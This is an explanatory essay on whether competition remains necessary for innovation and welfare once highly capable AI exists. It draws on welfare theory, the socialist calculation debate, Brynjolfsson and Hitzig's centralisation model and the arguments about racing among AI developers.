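# Whether competition is still needed for innovation and welfare once highly capable AI exists

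## What competition does for an economy, and what highly capable AI might change

Competition is rivalry between independent firms for customers, workers or discoveries. A firm that is alone in its market still faces competition if another could enter and take its customers. Most economists think competition makes people better off, and many countries have laws to protect it. But much of the case for it assumes that no single person or organisation can know, work out or invent very much. Highly capable AI, meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do, would put that assumption in doubt. Economists and AI researchers have therefore begun to debate whether innovation and welfare will still depend on competition once such AI exists, and whether competition to build it is safe.

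### Welfare, market power and efficiency

Economists judge competition mainly by its effect on welfare, which is what people gain from the economy. The usual measure adds consumers' gains to firms' profits. A consumer's gain on a purchase is the most she would have paid minus the price she paid. Someone who would have paid up to 9 for a meal and gets it for 2 gains 7. The total does not depend on who receives the gains, so a unit of profit counts as much as a unit saved by a shopper. It also leaves out things that people care about but do not buy, such as rights and relationships.

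Market power is a firm's ability to hold its price above its cost without losing most of its customers. A firm has less of it when those customers can easily go elsewhere. Tucker (2024), in *How does competition policy need to change*, gives the example of taxis. A traveller arriving at an airport used to have little choice of taxi firm or fare. Ride-sharing apps now use AI to predict demand and match drivers with riders. Where Uber and Lyft both operate, riders and drivers can easily switch between them, which limits what either company can charge.

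Efficiency, in ordinary speech, means doing a job without waste. Economists use the word more broadly, and the Productivity Commission's *On efficiency and effectiveness* (2013), a staff note from the Australian government's economic advisory body, separates three senses:

- **Allocative efficiency** means that the economy makes the goods people value most and that they go to those who value them. Firms should keep making a good until the benefit of one more unit no longer exceeds its cost.
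- **Productive efficiency** means that firms make those goods at the lowest possible cost.
- **Dynamic efficiency** means improvement over time, through investment, better products and better ways of making them.

An economy can be efficient in one sense and inefficient in another. It might distribute existing goods perfectly but never invent anything, or produce unwanted goods very cheaply. Much of the disagreement about AI and competition comes from people meaning different things by "efficiency".

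### One market with and without competition

Suppose demand for a product is P = 10 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units people buy. The most eager buyer would pay nearly 10, and the buyer of each further unit would pay a little less. Each unit costs 2 to make, no matter how many are made.

With many rival firms, one that charges 5 loses its customers to one that charges 4, and firms keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 2, below which they would lose money on every sale. At a price of 2, buyers take 8 units. Their total gain is the area of the triangle between the demand line and the price, ½ × 8 × 8 = 32. Firms make no profit beyond the ordinary return on their investment, which economists count as part of cost.

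If a single firm supplies the whole market and faces no threat of entry, its profit is (P − 2) × Q, or (8 − Q) × Q, which is largest when Q is 4. It therefore sells 4 units at a price of 6 and earns 4 × 4 = 16. Consumers gain only ½ × 4 × 4 = 8, so the total falls from 32 to 24.

Consumers are 24 worse off. Of that, 16 goes to the firm's owners as profit, and whether this transfer matters depends on who the owners are and one's views on distribution. The other 8 is lost to everyone, because four units go unsold that cost 2 each to make and that buyers value at between 2 and 6. The monopolist could sell them at a profit, but only by lowering its price on the units it already sells for 6.

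So far the monopolist has had the same costs as its rivals. A large organisation with very good AI might have lower costs, for instance because it coordinates production better than many separate firms could. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, where production is free.

| | Price | Quantity | Consumers' gain | Profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, unit cost 2 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
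| Monopoly, unit cost 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Monopoly, unit cost 0 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |

The monopoly produces more total welfare than competition once its unit cost drops below about 0.76, but consumers are worse off at any cost. Even if production is free, they gain 12.5, compared with 32 under competition at the old cost. AI could therefore make one big producer efficient enough to raise total welfare while leaving most customers worse off, unless they own shares in the firm or the state taxes it and passes the money on. The argument for a single producer also holds only if the saving depends on there being only one firm. If rivals could buy the same AI and also produce at zero cost, the price would fall to zero and consumers would gain 50.

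### The first welfare theorem

The first welfare theorem generalizes the result for a single competitive market. Suppose people can trade everything they care about, no buyer or seller has market power, no trade harms third parties, and everyone has full information. Then the outcome of competitive markets is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. People reach this outcome by pursuing their own interests, without anyone directing them, so economists often present the theorem as the precise form of Adam Smith's "invisible hand".

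The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) states that these strict assumptions never hold in practice. Market power, as in the monopoly example, is common. Harm to third parties is also common. For example, a factory that pays nothing for its smoke will produce more of it than its neighbours would agree to.

Having many firms is not enough to keep prices down if customers lack full information and cannot easily compare sellers. Joseph Stiglitz, who shared the 2001 Nobel memorial prize in economics, gives an example in an article for Econlib. Suppose many shops sell the same thing at the same price, and a customer has to spend a little time or money to visit a different one. Any shop can then raise its price by slightly less than that cost without losing customers. Every shop can do this, so they all do, and then each can do it again, until the price reaches the monopoly level.

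Stiglitz (1991), in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics*, reviews a more general theorem he proved with Bruce Greenwald, which states that market economies with imperfect information and missing markets are inefficient even by a standard that allows for those limits. In principle, a government could then make everyone better off. Stiglitz adds in the Econlib article that this holds only if officials have the right incentives, and that economists have found plenty of inefficiency in governments too.

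The theorem has two further limits that matter for AI. First, an outcome can be Pareto efficient even if one person owns nearly everything. Second, the theorem does not show that markets are better than every alternative. A planner who somehow knew everyone's wants and every firm's costs could have the same goods produced and give them to the same people. The case for competition over planning therefore rests mostly on what planners do not know and what nobody has yet invented.

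### The four jobs of competition

The U.S. Supreme Court gave a well-known summary of the expected benefits of competition in *Northern Pacific Railway Co. v. United States* (1958). A railway had sold and leased millions of acres on condition that the occupants ship their goods over its lines whenever its rates matched those of other carriers, so a competitor could win that traffic only by charging less than the railway. The Court held the condition unlawful. Justice Hugo Black wrote that American competition law rests on the premise that competition will bring the best use of resources, "the lowest prices, the highest quality and the greatest material progress", and will also help to preserve democratic institutions. He added that the law would require competition even if that premise were open to question.

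Black's list covers three of the four jobs that economists and lawyers usually credit to competition.

One benefit of competition is low prices. As Tucker explains it, each firm wants extra sales and can get them by charging less. The same motive leads firms to improve quality, and when many firms compete for customers with different tastes, buyers get more choice. The worked example and the first welfare theorem are both about this benefit, and they take the products and the technology as given.

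Black's list omits competition's role in using and creating knowledge. Producers can learn from prices what people want and how scarce things are, even though no one has collected that information in one place. For this reason, the economist Friedrich Hayek opposed central planning, in which one authority decides what firms produce and who gets it.

Competition also pushes firms to innovate, because a firm that doesn't improve loses customers to one that does. Firms also copy each other's improvements, which spreads them. Economists disagree more about whether competition increases innovation than about whether it lowers prices. Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow gave opposing accounts of whether monopoly or rivalry produces more innovation, and the question is still unsettled.

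Finally, competition disperses power. When many independent firms employ people and supply goods, no single owner can dictate terms to everyone else or to the government. The triangles in the worked example do not measure this benefit. Even a perfectly efficient monopoly that was generous to its customers would leave one organisation in control of something everyone needed.

### Competition in the economy and competition to build AI

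Questions about AI and competition often mix two kinds of competition. One is among the organizations across the economy that use AI, such as shops, hospitals, carmakers and law firms. The other is among AI developers, the firms or projects that train the most advanced general models.

Competition among AI developers and competition among other companies could each exist without the other. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought considers a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. Many companies could be free to adapt that project's models and compete to sell access to them, so customers would have rival suppliers that all depended on one developer. Conversely, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that powerful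 AI will lead to larger firms and more concentrated industries. This could happen even if several developers were selling the AI.

Unlike most firms, AI developers also compete to reach new levels of capability first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this contest without prices or customer demand. Developers choose how much of their computing power to devote to research, and faster developers are more likely to win a commercial prize. Their speed also adds to a risk of catastrophe that everyone bears, including people who never bought anything from them. Because of this harm to third parties, the first welfare theorem does not guarantee that the contest leads to an efficient outcome. Gan distinguishes limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output. Developers could in principle accept a limit on speed and still compete for customers,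 though Gan does not claim to have shown that exempting such a limit from competition law would be harmless.

### How capable AI is, and where the disagreement lies

AI has advanced so quickly that most descriptions of it are out of date. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and that at least 700 million people used AI weekly. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. More than a billion people use it. Superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best people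 at nearly all mental work, does not yet exist.

Four positions have emerged on the role of competition as AI becomes more capable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can do much of what markets do, because it can turn even tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words or data, into information a central office can store and act on. Those who follow Hayek reply that competition creates knowledge no planner has, because people discover what is worth making, and how cheaply it can be made, by trying to outdo one another. Gan argues that competition among AI developers is dangerous because each developer benefits from arriving earlier but bears only part of the risk its speed adds. Forethought tentatively concludes that the West should keep several developers as a check on power, because a single project would have no comparable rival to expose its misconduct or offer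 the public a similar product.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig disagree with Hayek's followers mainly about the wider economy, whereas Gan and Forethought are concerned with AI developers. Someone could consistently believe that AI will be able to plan most production and still want several organisations to control the AI, or defend open markets in the rest of the economy and still want a binding limit on how fast AI developers move.

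## The case that highly capable AI can do the work of markets

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a socialist planner could match the outcome of competitive markets by adjusting prices the way markets do, without first knowing everyone's wants and every firm's costs. Later writers added that computers could do the calculations, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig now argue that AI could also gather the knowledge a planner needs. Together, these claims are the strongest case that an economy with highly capable AI could manage without rivalry between firms.

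### A planning board that adjusts prices

*On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (Lange, 1936) proposes an economy in which people spend their income as they like and choose their own jobs. The state owns the firms, and a planning board sets the prices of machines, materials and other means of production. As *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) summarises the rules, managers must treat the board's prices as fixed, choose the mix of inputs with the lowest average cost, and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board then raises the price of anything in short supply, lowers the price of anything left over, and repeats this until supply matches demand.

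Suppose the product in the earlier example, where demand is P = 10 − Q and each unit costs 2, is a machine part. The board sets the price, and managers have orders to keep producing as long as a part costs less to make than that price. At a price of 5, buyers want 5 parts but managers keep making more, so parts pile up and the board cuts the price. If it cuts too far, to 1, buyers want 9 parts and managers make none. At a price of 2, buyers take 8 parts, as they would under competition. One state firm could supply all 8 if its managers obeyed the rule, which forbids them from making only 4 parts and charging 6, as a profit-seeking monopolist would.

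Lerner reached much the same rule more directly. In *Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics* (1937), he complained that socialist economists kept starting from competitive equilibrium when the more basic principle was marginal opportunity cost, which is what people give up elsewhere when resources go into one more unit of something. If that is the principle, competition is only one way of bringing prices into line with costs. In a review of Lerner's book *The Economics of Control* (1944), James Meade described him as a passionate believer in the price mechanism and in free choice for consumers and workers, who wanted to avoid "arbitrary centralised planning".

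Even Cottrell and Cockshott, who support planning, acknowledge that under Lange's scheme firms' plans will not fit together until the board finds the right prices. A factory that cannot get steel cannot deliver machines to the next factory, and the shortage spreads. In a market, scarce steel goes to whoever pays most, but Lange did not explain who would get it in his system. Ludwig von Mises also questioned whether salaried managers would take the risks that owners take.

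### Computing a plan

Three decades later Lange thought computers had removed the need for trial and error. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967) he wrote that his answer to critics who doubted that anyone could solve the equations would now be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer would solve them in under a second. He argued that the market was itself a computing device, but a slow one that might swing back and forth without settling.

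Lange also claimed that planning has an advantage over markets in guiding large investments. Today's prices reflect today's conditions, but a large investment changes those conditions. Building a television industry, for example, creates the demand for television sets. A planner can calculate the prices that would hold once the investment is complete, which cannot be observed in any existing market. But Lange still saw a place for markets, because some problems might be too complex for any computer and forecasts of what consumers would buy had to be checked against actual sales.

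Cottrell and Cockshott tried to show that the arithmetic of planning is feasible for a whole economy. The arithmetic is difficult because products are used to make other products. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and a tonne of coal uses up a tenth of a tonne of steel in equipment. To have 95 tonnes of steel left for final use, the economy must make 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal. A planner can find these figures in rounds: 95 tonnes of steel require 47.5 tonnes of coal, which require another 4.75 tonnes of steel, and so on, with each round smaller than the last. With many products, the problem becomes x = Ax + d, where x lists the total amounts to make, A lists the inputs each product needs, and d lists the amounts wanted for final use.

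The Soviet economy had roughly 10 million distinct products. Cottrell and Cockshott estimated how long a mid-1980s supercomputer running 200 million instructions a second would need to solve a system of that size.

| Method | Time for 10 million products |
|---|---|
| Solve the full system exactly | about 1.5 million years |
| Approximate it in 20 rounds | about 3 years |
| Approximate it in 20 rounds, skipping inputs a product does not use | about 17 minutes |

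The last step saves so much because a typical product has perhaps a hundred direct inputs, so nearly all the entries in A are zero. Modern computers are far faster, so computing time is no longer a serious objection to this kind of plan.

A plan that a computer has balanced can still call for things nobody wants, so Cottrell and Cockshott set the output of consumer goods by trial and error. Workers receive certificates for the hours they work. Shops begin by pricing each good at the hours of labour that went into it, directly and through its inputs, and then adjust prices until they sell their stock. If a good sells for more than its labour content, planners increase its output next time.

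Cockshott, in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990), tested a different method that shifts resources towards the industries furthest below their targets. The method balanced a simulated economy of 3,705 industries in just over 320 seconds on a computer that performed fewer than a million calculations a second. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of industries. But Cockshott generated the technologies, stocks and output targets at random. A real planner would need actual data for all of these, and Cockshott notes that the results would be only as good as the data.

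More recently, Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with markets in simulated economies of 150 sectors, scoring each system on eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality and pollution. Across ten economies the planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for a simulated market and 0.27 for a market with extra trading and hedging. These results are weak evidence about real economies, for reasons that Fernández Salguero sets out. The planner, unlike the market's firms, could use the table of which products go into which. Its score for rights violations was fixed at zero. And in a representative economy 41% of sectors had no firm, so the simulated market was bound to do badly at supplying them.

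New products are a harder problem for computed plans than scale. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, is sympathetic to planning but objects that these methods work only with products and techniques that have already been discovered. A planner who started from the input tables of 2023 would, after much effort, have "a perfect 2023 economy" in 2030. Cottrell and Cockshott's answer is an innovation budget, a share of society's labour set aside for experiments. They would split it between two or more agencies so that a person with an idea has more than one place to take it. This is sensible, but it brings back a little of the competition that planning was supposed to replace.

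### Why ownership affects effort

Faster computers do not answer Hayek's objection that planners lack local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig try to, using a model of a single business.

The business has a headquarters and two local managers. It could be a café chain whose assets are two cafés and their ovens. The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés, and then each decides how much effort to put in. A manager might spend months learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify that effort in advance, so the parties bargain over the earnings afterwards, and a manager who could do well on her own can hold out for more. Owning her café gives her something to fall back on, which makes the effort more worthwhile.

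The model divides earnings by the Shapley value, which gives each of the three parties the average of what it adds when they join the business one at a time in random order. Half the time, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she could earn alone. One time in six she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and one time in three she joins last and completes the business.

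Let v be the value that a little more effort by the manager creates when she works with headquarters and only her own café is available. Two numbers then describe the business:

- **λ (lambda), the coordination gain.** If headquarters directs both cafés together, the same effort creates λ times v. A λ of 1 means no gain from coordination.
- **α (alpha), local autonomy.** If the manager works without headquarters, her effort creates α times v. An α of 0 means she can do nothing alone, and an α of 1 means she loses nothing by going alone.

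The case where all three work together doesn't affect the comparison, because they then have both cafés whoever owns them. If the manager owns her café, the other two cases reward her extra effort with v/6 + αv/2. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has no oven when she is alone and earns nothing in that case, but her reward when she joins headquarters rises to λv/6. Central ownership therefore rewards her more if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold central ownership certainly produces more in total. With α at 0.3, reaching that point requires coordination to multiply the value of her effort by more than 1.9.

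In the model, the parties end up working together under either form of ownership, but ownership affects how hard they work beforehand. When headquarters does better, it is because of this effort and not because it draws up a better plan.

### What changes when local knowledge can move

In the case so far, headquarters could run a café without its manager. Now suppose that a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge, which she cannot pass on. Owning the second café then gives headquarters nothing without the second manager, so the coordination gain no longer affects the bargaining. Taking the cafés away from the managers weakens their incentive to work without strengthening headquarters' incentive. Local ownership is therefore better however large λ is. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's argument, and they accept it for a world in which local knowledge stays with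 the people who have it.

They think AI is ending headquarters' disadvantage in local knowledge. It turns paper records into searchable data, learns skills from recordings of experts at work, and finds patterns that no person could have listed. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but a retailer's head office can now learn this from checkout data. When headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the café, the comparison is again between λ and 1 + 3α.

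The case for centralisation needs a large coordination gain (λ) as well as capable AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig presented a simpler version of their model at a workshop in September 2025, with one headquarters, one entrepreneur and no coordination gain. In that version, once knowledge could move, either could be the better owner, depending on whose effort mattered more.

*The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives an earlier example of how much centralisation might add and who might lose by it. A wholesaler and a retailer earn revenue equal to the square root of the product of their efforts, and effort costs each of them half its square. When both have essential knowledge, they split the revenue equally. Each then gets only half of what extra effort brings in, so both choose an effort of only 1/4, and the surplus after costs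 is 3/16. If the wholesaler obtains the retailer's knowledge of local demand, it can hire the retailer to make the effort that maximises the surplus, 1/2, and make the same effort itself. The surplus rises by a third, to 1/4, but the retailer's share falls from 3/32 to nothing. The example assumes that the wholesaler can specify the retailer's effort in a contract, which is impossible in the café model.

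### How much headquarters can handle

A head office with access to all the relevant knowledge might still be unable to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N local units, of which headquarters can process only K. It gets the coordination gain from those K, but under central ownership all N managers have lost their fallback. If the managers are alike, central ownership certainly produces more when

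λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten cafés and an α of 0.3, the expression in the second bracket is about 1.37, and the threshold depends heavily on K:

| Cafés headquarters can process, out of 10 | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.67 |
| 5 | 2.73 |
| 10 | 1.37 |

Coordination must nearly triple the value of local effort when a human head office can follow five of the ten cafés, but must raise it by only 37% when AI lets the office follow all ten. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because AI plainly increases the capacity to take in and act on large amounts of information.

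The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership is better in the model when λ is above the threshold, but it may also be better below it, because the extra effort of headquarters might outweigh what the managers hold back. A falling threshold therefore widens the range of businesses in which central ownership is certain to be better, but doesn't show exactly where it becomes better than local ownership.

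### Evidence from shops

Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to give out free samples. Managers carried out the plan. In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores by satellite to its head office in Arkansas, and by 1991 its system was generating restocking orders for each store. Head office staff decided what every store would sell.

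Over the same decades, American retailing became more concentrated. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. The share of the four largest firms rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research finding that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff. Brynjolfsson and Benzell describe how the change affected small firms in Independence, Iowa. A new Walmart there sold $10 million of goods in its first full year, while the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. A dozen local businesses closed over the next four years.

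These cases show that firms can thrive when their central offices take over decisions that local managers used to make. They are much weaker evidence about an economy without competition. Mrs. Fields bought its flour and butter at market prices, and its customers could buy their biscuits elsewhere. Walmart grew by taking customers from other shops, and it would have lost them again if its central plans had been bad.

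The figures on concentration mostly reflect older technology, and cheap transport or lax merger policy could have contributed to the same trend. National shares are also a poor measure of how much choice a shopper has. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a study that found that most of the national increase since 1990 came from chains spreading into new areas. When a chain opens in a town, the national figure rises even if shoppers there have one more shop to choose from.

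### Limits, and Goldfarb's reply

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that some decisions would stay local. AI learns common situations from data but has had more trouble with rare ones, and an experienced radiologist may recognise a condition that rarely appears in training data. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for Earth, and trading firms put their computers next to the exchange. The law can also keep decisions local, through merger control, privacy rules or requirements that a human decide, and people may prefer a human judge.

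Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to shrink. They reply that the point about rare cases assumes people will stay better than AI at something, when the question was what happens if AI can do all mental work. That reply is fair, but it doesn't apply to legal limits, which better AI does not remove. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also allow that local decisions may have the advantage in periods of turbulence and innovation, which could describe much of the transition to highly capable AI.

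The economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise decisions but thinks it could just as well decentralise them. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply, he points out that headquarters has know-how too. A café chain's head office understands marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers much of what the local manager does. If AI can extract tacit knowledge, it can give a café owner the head office's skills, so that she could forecast demand and manage her stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig grant that AI could have this effect, but they expect centralisation to keep its advantage where coordination matters a lot.

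In their formula, AI that makes a manager more capable on her own raises α. With ten cafés and a headquarters able to process all of them, increasing α from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the threshold from 1.37 to 2.10, still below the 2.73 needed when headquarters could process only five. So greater local ability does not necessarily cancel the effect of greater central capacity.

Goldfarb's point about platforms is more fundamental because it concerns λ. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify give small sellers shared logistics, payments and analysis but leave business decisions to them. If independent firms can get most of the benefits of coordination this way, λ is close to 1 and common ownership adds little, so the condition for central ownership fails at any appreciable level of local autonomy. However, the platform may become powerful, and sellers who depend on it are less independent than they seem.

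Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answered the idea that AI will strengthen local firms by citing evidence that a single AI agent often does better than several working together. That evidence is irrelevant to who should own local firms such as cafés, because many owners can each run a single agent and one owner can run many.

Goldfarb's prediction depends on small firms having access to AI about as good as large firms have. He is optimistic, noting that 40% of working-age American adults had used generative AI by late 2024. But he adds that competition among AI developers and rules that allow open models would help keep access wide. A developer with no competitors could sell to everyone, or it could reserve its best system for itself or a few favoured customers. Competition in the wider economy may therefore depend on competition among developers.

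### From one firm to a whole economy

Goldfarb has "quibbles with the leap" from the model to conclusions about Hayek, command economies and socialism. He leaves the matter to others, but the doubt is justified, partly because the model has no customers or rival firms and takes the value of the cafés' output as given. A real chain learns that value from what people will pay when they could go elsewhere. A headquarters that owned every business would need some other way to value steel, coffee and labour.

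The model also measures the business's surplus rather than welfare. If one headquarters bought every café in a city and raised prices, that surplus would rise while welfare fell, as in the monopoly example with unchanged costs. Lange's planner would not do this, because it must follow a rule that ties price to cost. A giant private firm also makes its decisions centrally, but it would need competitors or a regulator to make it behave like that planner.

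The assumption of a single λ becomes less plausible as the business grows, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the symmetry assumption behind it "quite strong". Two cafés may gain a lot from sharing suppliers and recipes, but a café and a shipyard have almost nothing to coordinate beyond the prices of what they buy and sell. When headquarters can process everything and there are very many units, the threshold drops to roughly 1 + α, but unrelated businesses with any real autonomy would still not reach it. The model supports larger firms in industries whose parts depend heavily on one another, and several such firms could still compete in each industry.

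Extending this argument to an economy with no rival firms also requires Lange and Lerner's proposals. AI would supply the local knowledge and processing capacity, and a public board would set prices and the rule that keeps them near cost. Together, these answer more of the traditional objections than either does alone. But the system would still rely on managers, or the AI systems that replace them, to report costs truthfully and follow the rule with no competitor to show that the job could be done for less.

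## The case that competition creates knowledge no planner can have

The best-known case against central planning comes from the Austrian school, a group of economists who study markets as a process of learning. This case, often called "the knowledge problem", contains at least four arguments, and highly capable AI affects each differently. Ludwig von Mises argued that planners would have no real prices for steel or machines. Friedrich Hayek argued first that knowledge is scattered among many people, and later that people discover some facts only when firms compete. Israel Kirzner argued that someone can have all the information and still not notice what to do with it. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, draw on this tradition to argue that better computers and AI cannot replace the discoveries that competition produces.

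### Prices for steel and machines

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) argued that even planners who knew exactly which goods people wanted could not find the cheapest way to make them. Consumer goods would have exchange values in a socialist economy, because people could swap cigars for cigarettes. But steel, coal and machines would have no prices, because the state would own them all and never sell them to another owner.

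His example is a new railway. The state should build it only if the transport savings exceed the value of the labour, iron, coal and machinery it uses, and planners cannot add those together without a common unit. Suppose one route needs 1,000 tonnes of steel and 50,000 hours of labour, while another needs 600 tonnes and 70,000 hours. The second route is cheaper if a tonne of steel is worth more than 50 hours of labour. Engineers cannot work out whether it is by studying the two routes, because the relative value of steel and labour depends on what the rest of the economy could do with them.

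Counting costs in hours of labour, as Cottrell and Cockshott later proposed, does not solve the problem. Mises imagined two products that each take ten hours of labour, including the labour that goes into their raw material. One product uses twice as much of the material as the other. Under labour accounting, they cost the same, however scarce the material is.

Mises also answered the point that large companies already plan internally. He wrote that a company's managers can tell whether one of its branches is wasteful only because they can value the branch's materials and labour at prices set by other people's trades. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, apply this to the size of firms. They follow the economist Ronald Coase, who explained that a firm does a job itself when that costs less than paying someone else to do it. Managers need outside prices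 to make that comparison, so if one company bought every business in the economy, its managers could not tell that it had grown too big.

Prices do not require private owners, however. Given a full list of resources, production methods and goals, the calculation that finds the best plan also gives the value of one more tonne of steel. If an extra tonne would save 60 hours of labour elsewhere, the second railway route is cheaper. Economists call these values shadow prices, and an AI that had the list could work them out. Mises himself accepted that an economy in which nothing changed could, in principle, do without market prices. In a real economy methods and wants keep changing, so someone has to keep finding out what belongs on the list. In *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) therefore consider the debate still open, and they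 think the Austrian conclusion depends more on what computers can do than its defenders recognise.

### The price of tin

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek conceded that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. His first argument concerns everyday facts, such as that a ship is about to sail half-empty, a machine is standing idle, or a warehouse has spare stock that could cover a shortage. The people nearby know these things, and can act on them in time only if the decision is theirs.

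Those people also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and they learn most of it from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to other metals. Those metals become more expensive, and their users cut back as well. Hardly any of these people have heard about the mine, and they would have done the same if a new use for tin had caused the shortage.

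Hayek described competition as planning by many separate people rather than by one authority. He placed monopoly halfway between the two and remarked that few people like it when they see it. His argument therefore also counts against the very large private firms that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect.

Better technology weakens this argument more than the others. Hayek wrote that local knowledge "cannot enter into statistics", because statisticians lump together things that differ in place and quality. A central office with highly capable AI could track every ship, machine and pallet separately, so it would not need to lump them together. It might still use prices to simplify its calculations, but these could be shadow prices, which can be calculated without a market.

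AI does not remove people's reasons for keeping knowledge to themselves. A factory manager who expects a higher quota next year will understate what the factory can produce. Even Cottrell and Cockshott, in a passage that Boettke and Candela quote, accept that planners need to give people incentives to supply accurate information. If the planner's own AI systems replaced the manager and reported honestly, this problem would shrink. Consumers would still know best what they wanted, and the planner would have to let them choose in order to learn it.

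### Skills that people cannot put into words

Hayek's followers often add that much local knowledge is tacit. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell". *AI won't fix central planning* (2026), an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people building AI, gives the example of a bank manager discussing a loan. She senses that something is wrong with the borrower's story but cannot list the cues that made her think so.

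The weakness of this argument is that a central office can acquire knowledge even when the people who have it cannot explain it, as driving shows. Polanyi wrote that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. He was right about theory, but self-driving cars now carry passengers, because a machine can learn the skill from examples and practice without anyone having to describe it.

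The Cosmos Institute replies that driving is a narrow physical task, whereas the bank manager is interpreting another person. It adds that any AI trained on such meetings would depend on earlier human choices about what to record. A reader's comment under the essay makes a good objection, which is that people who predicted AI would keep failing at particular tasks have often been wrong over the past decade. The bank needs to know whether the borrower will repay, and it can compare the AI's record on that with the manager's, even if the AI does not experience the meeting as she does. The manager may keep one advantage, because a borrower might tell a neighbour things he would hide from a machine.

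Thinking Machines, an AI developer led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, also draws on Hayek and Polanyi. Its essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (July 2026) accepts that AI can advance quickly on its own in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and all the relevant information is available. But in a shop or a restaurant, people keep revising their goals and learning new ways to reach them. The company concludes that each organisation should continually adapt AI to its own knowledge. It cites Toyota, which in 2014 brought expert craftsmen back onto its production line so that their knowledge and skills would keep growing.

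Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It builds tools for customising AI models, and the essay acknowledges that the company benefits when customers make use of what sets them apart. The company released its first model five days after the essay appeared (Ghaffary 2026, *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*). The Toyota example is also weak evidence about highly capable AI, because the machines of 2014 could not learn a craft as people do. Even if every workplace keeps producing new knowledge, one organisation could own them all and let the AI in each keep learning, so the argument supports local learning more than separate ownership.

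### The Sony Walkman

Hayek's later argument would hold even if a planner could collect everything that people already knew. He made it in a 1968 lecture, translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He said it would be absurd to hold a contest if everyone knew in advance who would win. Competition between firms is likewise worthwhile only because nobody knows beforehand which products people will want or who can make them most cheaply.

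The Cosmos Institute illustrates this with the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita had seen people taking large stereos to the beach and listening to music in their cars. The rest of the company objected, and Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Morita went ahead anyway, and it sold well. According to the institute, no survey could have settled the matter, because the Walkman's existence helped create the demand for it. Boettke and Giguère (2026) make a similar point about prices in *Markets and Machines*. When lithium becomes more expensive, the new price results from competition among buyers and sellers, so an AI could not have collected it beforehand.

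An AI that matched or exceeded people would weaken this argument without defeating it. Morita made a correct forecast from facts that anyone could have observed, and a capable AI might have made it too. It might also have advised Sony against many products that failed. But people's response to a new product depends on fashion, what their friends buy and whatever else goes on sale that year. The only sure way to check a forecast of that response is to sell the product. Better forecasts would reduce the number of trials an economy needs, but probably not to zero.

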